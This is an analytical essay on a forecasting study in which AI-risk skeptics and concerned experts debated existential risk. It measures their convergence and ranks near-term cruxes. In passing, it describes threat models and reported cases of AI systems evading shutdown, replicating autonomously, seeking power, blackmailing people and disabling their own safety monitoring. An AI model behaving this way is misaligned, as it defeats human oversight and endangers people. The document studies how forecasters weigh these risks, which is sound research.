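In log odds, the concerned group's median fell from −1.099 to −1.386, and the skeptics' rose from −6.907 to −6.724. The gap shrank by 0.470, which is 8% of the original 5.808. The concerned group accounts for about three-fifths of that change in log odds, but nearly all of it in percentage points, because the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 points.

Log odds is the right scale for judging persuasion, and by that standard the gap barely narrowed. The change matters more for decisions that depend on the absolute risk. For example, a government that set its spending on precautions in proportion to the concerned group's median would spend a fifth less after the study than before.

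Even 8% is probably too high an estimate of the discussion's effect. If the concerned participant who reacted to the news had stayed at 25%, the gap between the medians would have narrowed by 3% measured in log odds and by less than 0.1% measured in percentage points. The gap between the means narrowed by about a sixth measured in percentage points but only about 2% measured in log odds, because the skeptics' mean fell as well.

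In the tournament, the superforecasters and AI experts had far less time to discuss AI, and they closed 18% of a gap that was smaller in log odds. The two studies selected people differently and many of the tournament's experts dropped out, so we can't safely conclude that longer discussion makes people more stubborn. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that the tournament's participants failed to agree because they ran out of time.

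Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together that showed the conditions under which each side's prediction held. The 22 people discussing AI could not run an experiment to test their forecasts for the year 2100.

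### Killing most people and killing everyone

The two sides disagreed about how much damage AI might do, not just about whether anyone would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this using their question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, for which the median forecast was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned.

The skeptics' median for this event is about eight times their median for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's is only 1.6 times as high. So the possibility that some people survive lowers the skeptics' figures for existential catastrophe more than the concerned group's. But the gap between the groups in log odds is still 3.84 for this event, compared with 5.34 for existential catastrophe. Different views about survival can therefore account for a little over a quarter of the disagreement, and most of the rest is about whether AI will cause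 a disaster on this scale.

A forum thread shows why the two sides treated the step from 60% to 100% so differently. Several skeptics thought it required much greater capability. One, under the alias Hank, suggested that a failed genetic modification of a major crop such as rice could lead to chaos and mass death, while killing everyone would take weapons that don't yet exist. Another, Dean, pointed out that people may want to kill a large part of humanity but rarely want to kill all of it, so human misuse of AI raises the probability of the smaller disaster much more than the larger one.

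Pascal, a concerned participant, replied that any AI able to kill 60% of people would probably be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone. Kim, a skeptic, argued that a more powerful AI would have less to fear from people and so less reason to exterminate them, while a weaker one would have more reason to try but would be more likely to fail. This is a good argument against the scenario in which an AI kills in self-defence. It is much weaker against the concerned group's other scenario, in which people die as a side effect of an AI using up the resources they need to live, because a more powerful AI would use more of them.

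A separate thread, on how much effort extermination would take, produced some agreement on what would matter. Pascal asked whether it would change the skeptics' minds to learn that an AI could wipe out humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, a skeptic who had argued that extermination would take "maximum persistent effort", said that it would. Pascal then suggested that the answer depends on how fast AI makes the world economy grow. At 15% a year for 30 years, extinction would probably still take a large share of the AI's resources, but at 30% a year for more than 30 years it could take only a small share. The organisers had hoped for exchanges like this, in which one side named a fact that would change its mind and the other looked for a way to measure it. But nobody could look up the answer in 2023, or expect to by 2030.

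### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. They grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. One of the arguments concerned alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Another concerned instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

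| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
| Extinction requires many things to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for high risk is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably control dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm many people | Yes | Not separately |
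| 2100 is too soon | Yes | Not separately |
| **For higher risk** | | |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Yes | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to new technology | Yes | Yes |
| AI progress is fast | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful technology that people don't understand is risky in itself | Not separately | Yes |

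The match is good, and it answers Scott Alexander's objection that people in the tournament may not have heard the arguments for AI risk. These skeptics had read the arguments, questioned experts about them and could list most of them, but their median forecast was still 0.12%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics did not mention the argument that survival requires many things to go right, the reverse of their own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If they missed it altogether, they missed a large part of why the other side starts from a high probability. But the evidence that they missed it is thin. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the survey, and another had explained it on the forum, where the skeptics could read it.

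The survey was also a fairly easy test. The organisers sorted the answers themselves, and an argument could appear on a group's list even if few of its members had given it. A harder test would have had each participant write out the other side's full case, then asked members of that side to pick out the imitations. The organisers never asked participants whether they felt understood, but some volunteered that the other group had misread them or got facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

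More important, people can list an argument without seeing how it leads anyone to a particular number. On one call, Wesley, a concerned participant, pressed Blake, a skeptic, about AI safeguards. Blake said that the current ones looked inadequate and that people might not invent better ones in time, and admitted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of about one in a thousand. Wesley understood each statement but not how they fitted together, and the moderator was still confused when the call ended. Blake enjoyed the conversation and came away with a better sense of Wesley's position.

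Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Their report's summary calls the evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as causes of the disagreement "moderate", but its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" fits better, because the survey shows that each side knew the other's main arguments, but not that either side understood how much weight the other gave them.

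### What the design leaves open

The organisers built part of the gap into the study when they chose whom to invite. If every skeptic had been below 1% and every concerned participant above 10%, the groups would have started at least 2.4 apart in log odds, about two-fifths of the actual distance. (In the event, two skeptics started above 1% and two concerned participants below 10%, on a question slightly different from the tournament's.)

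Recruitment may also have made agreement harder to reach. The skeptics had already spent months in the tournament, with AI experts on their teams, and still put the risk below 1%. Superforecasters whom the tournament had persuaded to give a higher estimate were ineligible. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety and had presumably heard the usual objections. The study shows how much eight weeks of discussion moves people like these, and people with less settled views might have moved further.

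The concerned group spent much less time on the project than the skeptics did, and nobody gave them a reading list of skeptical work, so the study is a better test of whether the case for AI risk would persuade skeptics than of whether skeptical arguments would persuade the concerned. Yet the concerned group's median moved further, in both log odds and percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and they wonder whether personality differences explain some of the disagreement. With 11 people on each side, they can't separate personality from profession or prior opinion.

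The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made the same forecasts in April and May without talking to the other side, so the organisers couldn't separate the effect of discussion from that of the news. The participants' own explanations are a poor substitute because people don't always know what changed their minds, or what would. When the organisers asked about possible AI policies as cruxes, concerned participants often expected the policies to make little difference to their forecasts. But during the eight weeks, the prospect of such policies led some of these participants to lower their forecasts substantially.

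## Finding which near-term events would move each group

The two sides were still far apart after eight weeks of discussion, but they also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. By the participants' own forecasts, the best crux they found that resolves by 2030 would close about a twentieth of the gap. If they disagreed mainly about what AI will do in the next few years, a good crux should close much more of it.

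### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Besides the 250 or so ideas from participants and staff, the organisers looked at cruxes that AI experts had proposed for another of the institute's projects. The fortnightly rounds produced 33 ten-minute "flash" questions. Three of the four in-depth questions were fuller versions of flash questions: whether evaluators find that AI models have certain dangerous abilities, whether AI causes two disasters of increasing size, and whether the US government adopts at least five of 12 AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The fourth was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

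The organisers chose these 37 questions by judgement and have no forecasts for the 200 ideas they dropped, so one of those may be a better crux.

For each question, participants gave the chance that the event happens and their probability of existential catastrophe if it does. The organisers worked out the third number, the probability if it doesn't happen. Writing C for the crux and U for the "ultimate question" of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100,

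P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)].

As the previous section explained, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. Some answers break this rule. For example, someone might put the overall risk at 0.1% but see a 20% chance of a crux that would raise it to 1%. That branch alone contributes 0.2%, which is more than the overall risk they stated. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, 2% of the total.

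Participants could also read the conditional question in two ways, considering either only how the event would change the risk or everything they could infer from it about the world in 2030. If Congress passes strict AI laws, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage may also mean that something alarming has happened. Most participants seem to have taken the second reading, so a forecaster who gives a higher risk if new regulation passes doesn't necessarily think regulation does harm.

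### Value of information: how much a crux matters to one person

An event can be strong evidence and still make a poor crux, because it will almost certainly never happen. Value of information (VOI) allows for this by weighting each possible change of mind by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

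KL(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, then KL(a, b) is how much they gain on average by forecasting a instead of b when a is right. VOI is therefore the improvement in score that a forecaster expects from learning how the crux turns out.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens her estimate will be 28%. By the formula for the third number, her estimate if it doesn't happen must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, which fit the published figures:

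| Outcome | Chance | Alice's new estimate | KL from 20% | Chance × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| It doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| VOI | | | | 0.0045 |

The number 0.0045 means little by itself, and it depends on the base of the logarithm. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of how well AI models choose informative questions, use the same measure with base 2, which would make Alice's figure 0.015. A more useful number is the percent of maximum, which compares a crux with a perfect one whose answer would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The VOI of a perfect crux is

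−p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p),

where p is her current estimate. At 20% this is 0.217, so Alice's crux is worth 2.08% of the maximum. That is close to the median for some of the concerned group's best cruxes.

### Why someone at 0.1% can expect only small updates

The maximum is 0.24 for someone who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and 0.0034, about a seventieth as much, for someone who puts it at 0.1%. The second person is already nearly sure that the catastrophe won't happen, so even learning the true answer would almost certainly just confirm that belief.

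The averaging rule limits how often such a person can expect to become worried. Someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a man who puts the risk at one in a million. He should expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

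A low VOI among skeptics follows from their low starting estimate, so it doesn't show that they are closed-minded. Percent of maximum corrects for that low estimate. The limit also applies only to how much skeptics expect to change their minds. They can still change their minds a great deal if an event they think very unlikely happens.

### Value of discrimination: whether a crux brings two people together

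A crux might matter a lot to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. To measure this, Rosenberg and colleagues first define the disagreement between two estimates, a and b, as what each person would gain in score by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a).

This simplifies to (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b), which is the gap in percentage points multiplied by the gap in log odds. The measure therefore combines the two scales on which the groups had converged by such different amounts.

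Value of discrimination (VOD) is today's disagreement minus the disagreement that remains, on average, after the crux resolves:

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)].

The pair should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative. Dividing the result by D(now) gives the percent of maximum. The weight w is the chance that C happens. The two people usually disagree about that too, so the formula uses a compromise, the square root of the product of their odds.

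In a made-up example of a nearly perfect crux, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree almost entirely because Alice thinks the growth has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

A strong crux exists whenever two people agree on what an event would mean but disagree on whether it will happen. Alice and Bob are a counterexample to Rosenberg and colleagues' suggestion that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a crux that would bring them together, because if they had one they would already disagree less. The absence of strong cruxes in the study is therefore informative, because it means most pairs would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed about these near-term events.

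### The best shared crux

The forecasting question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade being shut down. METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs, and one of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of them. The next most successful question was the best crux for seven.

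For the median pair, Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned), the in-depth forecasts were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators find it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise chance of a finding is 22.17%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues say this narrows the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they seem to have applied the 5.35% to the gap in points, though it is a percentage of D. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a fall of about 1 point instead of 1.2.

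If evaluators make the finding, Blake and Yael both raise their estimates, but Yael's rises much more, so the gap between them grows. The gap narrows only if evaluators haven't made the finding by 2030, because Yael would then be less worried.

Even that one point of expected convergence depends on the compromise probability. If Yael is right that the finding has a 31.5% chance, her two conditional estimates average out to 22.9%, and the expected gap doesn't shrink at all. If Blake is right that the chance is 15%, the gap should shrink to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from the possibility that Yael overestimates how likely the finding is.

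The group medians differ a lot from this pair. If evaluators make the finding, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, and the concerned group's median would be 25%. The distance between the groups' medians would fall by 40% in log odds, from 5.81 to 3.50, but would hardly change in percentage points. This narrowing has little effect on the expected figures because the median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance.

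The concerned group thought the event was much more likely than the skeptics did. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined the skeptics' conditional estimates with the concerned group's probability of the event, the question's median value of information for skeptics was about 120 times as high as with the skeptics' own probabilities. So if the concerned group is right about AI over the next few years, many skeptics will learn far more from this question than they expect.

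### What would move each side

These are the medians for some of the strongest cruxes. (Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.)

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.78% | 1.35% |
| | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
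| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.39% | 2.43% |
| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| The 2022 tournament's superforecasters reach a median of 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.67% | 0.43% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.89% | 2.04% |
| | Skeptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
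| Top superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone | Concerned | 40% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.82% | 1.51% |
| | Skeptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Apart from the evaluators' finding, the two sides would mostly be watching for different events. Four of the concerned group's top five cruxes were about either progress on alignment or signs that it is failing. The skeptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would seek power by default, and their top cruxes included lethal technology, an AI system that swings an election by itself, and developers shutting down a system that had sought power. Research that settled one side's doubts would often leave the other side's view unchanged.

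Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned they were alignment researchers. Participants may simply have been conforming, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too.

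That makes sense, but it makes these questions less useful as cruxes, because a skeptic who would follow the superforecasters hasn't said what would persuade them. The skeptics' second-best crux has the same problem, because it is also about superforecasters' opinions, in this case on lethal technology.

Trust was also lopsided. Concerned participants would take some notice if superforecasters changed their minds, but of the nine skeptics who answered the question about whether alignment researchers would become less worried, seven would ignore the result completely. One of them, Gus, reasoned that these researchers think so differently from him that a change in their views might not be a reason to change his own. This question had the most negative VOD of all, at −10.33% of the maximum, because in the likelier outcome, where the researchers don't become less worried, the concerned participants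 become more worried and the skeptics don't change their forecasts.

Some individuals also had stronger cruxes than the group medians suggest. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median was 5.29% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a skeptic at 1%, one example of a crux about as strong as the skeptics' median is an event with a 20% chance of happening that would move the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Both medians are probably too high, because the best of more than 30 hasty answers will often be the one with the largest error.

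### Questions that would move neither side

Six questions had no value for the median participant on either side:

- US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- AI alone writes at least five published academic review articles and five top-ten apps.
- Researchers publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields pursuing convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.
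- At least 40% of a panel from other sciences agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.
- AI becomes a top priority for at least twice as large a share of one US party's voters as of the other's.
- The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment.

More than half of each group saw no connection between 4% economic growth and the risk from AI. Some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. For other questions, the problem was the wording. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources. But Ume, a concerned participant, expected published examples to be easy to produce, and Wesley thought everything depended on who was judging them.

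The groups' forecasts differed most on the question about required testing. The concerned group's median probability was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%, the widest gap in percentage points on any of the 37 questions. Yet the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of existential risk whatever the answer. The groups can therefore disagree sharply about a near-term event without that being why they disagree about 2100.

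### How far to trust these answers

Participants were predicting how their own minds would change, often in ten minutes, and some of the predictions were unstable. The clearest example is the question about two AI disasters of increasing size, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion in damage. In the flash round, the concerned group's median risk given this event was 37%. After an hour's thought it was 17%, so the event now lowered their estimate of the risk instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. One person might imagine a disaster that frightens governments into acting, while another might see proof that nobody can control AI.

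The rankings are also uncertain because each side had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the rankings by drawing many simulated groups from the participants, counting some people more than once and leaving others out, and ranking the questions again for each group.

The concerned group's top few questions kept their ranks. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

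A separate and more laborious search also found only weak cruxes, which suggests that the first search didn't simply miss an obvious one. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters at length, turned their ideas into 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters rate the questions as evidence about human extinction from AI. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but the best one scored only 3.55% of the maximum. That question was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

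The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a deeper objection, pointing out that people often disagree because they see the world differently. A list of conditional questions can show which events matter to whom, provided everyone pictures the same event. But when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a harmless glitch that technically counts. Their answers would then differ even if they would react the same way to any actual event.

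### Where six cruxes stand in December 2026

More than half of the time between the study and the end of 2030 is still to come, but AI has already produced one of the events and something close to another:

| Crux | Chance in 2023: concerned | Chance in 2023: skeptics | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | Happened |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 5% | Arguable |
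| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | Open |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | Open |
| US growth averages 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Open |

A crux resolves when the event happens or the deadline passes, whether or not anyone changes their forecast. Dai and colleagues measure changes directly by comparing prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, in the 24 hours before and after a crux resolves. The only figures for the 22 participants are their 2023 predictions of what they would think after a crux resolved. Someone would have to ask them again to learn whether a crux has changed their minds.

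The mathematics question required AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but the question requires only that people found the key pieces by prompting an AI system. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers formally decides whether a solution counts.

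Both groups thought this event unlikely, the concerned group more so. It should barely change their estimates of the risk, so an impressive advance in AI can resolve a crux without reducing the disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if the event happened and 23.75% if it didn't, and the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

**Shutdown after power-seeking.** This event requires developers to try to "disable or destroy" an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it has sought power in one of several listed ways, such as hacking on its own initiative or trying to get around its developers' controls. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described agents that weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI also reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation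 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The behaviour seems to fit the list, but a temporary pause is a weak example of disabling a system, and the question doesn't specify who decides whether it counts. The concerned group's median would be 30% if it counts and 17.78% if it doesn't, while the skeptics' would be 0.20% or 0.12%. A technicality shouldn't move anyone that far, so what matters is whether participants had this kind of behaviour in mind.

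The question about evaluators resolves positively if METR or a project with similar aims concludes that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The evidence must come from real conditions or a close simulation. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided. That hacking result doesn't establish all three abilities, but the question can still resolve positively at any time before the end of 2030.

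**Required testing.** This event occurs only if the US government implements "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to top models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. Three major proposals are before Congress, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Some readers of the question might count an informal system that companies can't easily refuse, though it doesn't meet the question's plain wording. The median participant on either side would give the same estimate of the risk under either reading.

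This question resolves positively if at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Nate Soares and Rohin Shah) say by 2030 that their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 has halved. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* reports that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. A takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, and he gave no figure to compare with an earlier one, but he doesn't sound like someone whose estimate has halved. If he doesn't change his mind, three of the other four would have to. If the question resolves negatively, the concerned group's median would rise to 32.39% and the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%.

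The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). The question is about average growth over seven years, so one quarter is weak evidence of how it will resolve.

The organisers asked participants about each event separately, never about what they would believe if several happened together. The answers can't simply be added up, because the same advance in AI could cause more than one of the events. A skeptic who would not be moved by a mathematical proof alone, or by an AI evading its monitors alone, might be moved if both happened within three months.

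## Separating disagreement about timing from disagreement about outcome

The near-term events that participants considered account for little of the gap, so most of it must concern what happens after 2030. The two sides might expect the same disaster but centuries apart, or they might expect powerful AI at about the same time and disagree about whether it does harm. Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The skeptics' median probability that at least one would occur was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

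### The thousand-year survey

The first six outcomes in this table counted as bad. The figures are medians for 2100, assuming nothing other than AI wipes out humanity first.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 0.01% | 3% |
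| AI, or people using it, cuts the population to under half its 2023 level | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| AI is in wide use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| AI is in wide use and well-being is above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
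| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

Well-being here means how people in the median country rate their own lives. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7. The concerned group gave the best outcome almost three times the probability that the skeptics did, so they weren't more pessimistic about everything. They expected AI to turn out either very well or very badly, while the skeptics expected something in between.

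Rosenberg and colleagues then asked when one of the six bad outcomes would occur:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The headline figures of 30% and 40% are what remains after subtracting the last row from 100%. (Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

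The skeptics expect more risk after 2100 than the concerned group does. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the skeptics' figures imply an annual risk of about 0.10% until 2100, 0.14% in the following century and 0.03% after that. The concerned group's figures imply 0.56%, 0.05% and 0.002%. The concerned group seems to expect a single dangerous transition, after which the survivors are fairly safe. The skeptics' risk is lower but lasts much longer. However, a group median could hide a sharp peak in each person's forecast if the peaks fall in different centuries.

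### Longer horizon or broader outcomes?

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented the result as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is true, but the survey changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes. These are the medians for four versions of the question:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap (points) | Ratio | Gap (log odds) |
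|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| AI kills over 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 | 3.84 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 | 1.88 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

If we broaden the outcomes first and then extend the deadline, the broader outcomes account for about 70% of the convergence in log odds, and the later deadline accounts for the rest. Measured in percentage points, though, the broader outcomes widen the gap from 19.9 to 27.4, and only the later deadline narrows it.

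The order in which we extend the deadline and broaden the outcomes also matters. If we extend the deadline first, the survey results allow either change to explain nearly all the agreement, because the survey had no question about the probability of extinction alone over a thousand years. If the skeptics thought hardly any of the bad outcomes after 2100 would be extinction, extending the deadline would leave the gap almost unchanged, and the broader outcomes would explain nearly all the agreement. If they thought most of those outcomes would be extinction, their thousand-year probability of extinction could exceed 20%, close to the concerned group's, and the longer deadline would explain nearly all of it.

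The two groups also differed on which disasters were most likely, at least this century. Low well-being makes up more than four-fifths of the skeptics' total probability for the six outcomes by 2100, while extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's. These shares are rough because they come from adding medians. Two people might both put the chance of a bad outcome at a third and still want different policies if one is trying to prevent a surveillance state and the other is trying to keep an AI from killing everyone.

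### Powerful AI by 2100, but human rule until 2450

The groups agreed that AI will probably become very capable this century. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The skeptics' median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never" and one gave no answer, so the skeptics' date depends on a few people's guesses about a very distant future. Displacement is also not necessarily bad. One skeptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take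 power and would mostly be upset if it didn't, because they thought the AI would have learned human values in training.

The skeptics therefore expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that runs the world. Their written reasons, and follow-up calls with three of them, suggest why. The last 5% of tasks may include important ones that still need people, just as rare situations delayed driverless cars. AI's physical skills may also lag behind its mental ones, and it would need physical skills to control resources. Two skeptics expected only limited gains from training on text, and said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as humans do. Others thought AI would remain a tool, that people or other AIs would keep it under control, or that humans and machines would gradually merge.

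The agreement about powerful AI may hide a disagreement about dates, because someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2095 can both put 90% on "by 2100". Forecasts of economic growth suggest that it does. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, compared with 2% for the skeptics. Every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's.

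Learning whether such growth occurs wouldn't resolve the disagreement about danger. If it did occur, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, would move in opposite directions. Vincent would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because he thinks AI that can transform the economy can probably also do great harm. Stella would put it at 1% if the growth happened and 19.8% if it didn't. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took fast growth as proof that people had learned to control very capable systems. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would increase their expected disagreement by about 5%.

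### Four disagreements about the longer run

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted most of the written arguments about existential catastrophe into four disagreements.

One disagreement is about the speed of progress. Skeptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require conceptual breakthroughs and much better robots, followed by a long period of adoption. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Concerned participants replied that combining existing methods might be enough, and that AI would speed up its own development once it could do research. They also thought AI could act without robots, through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

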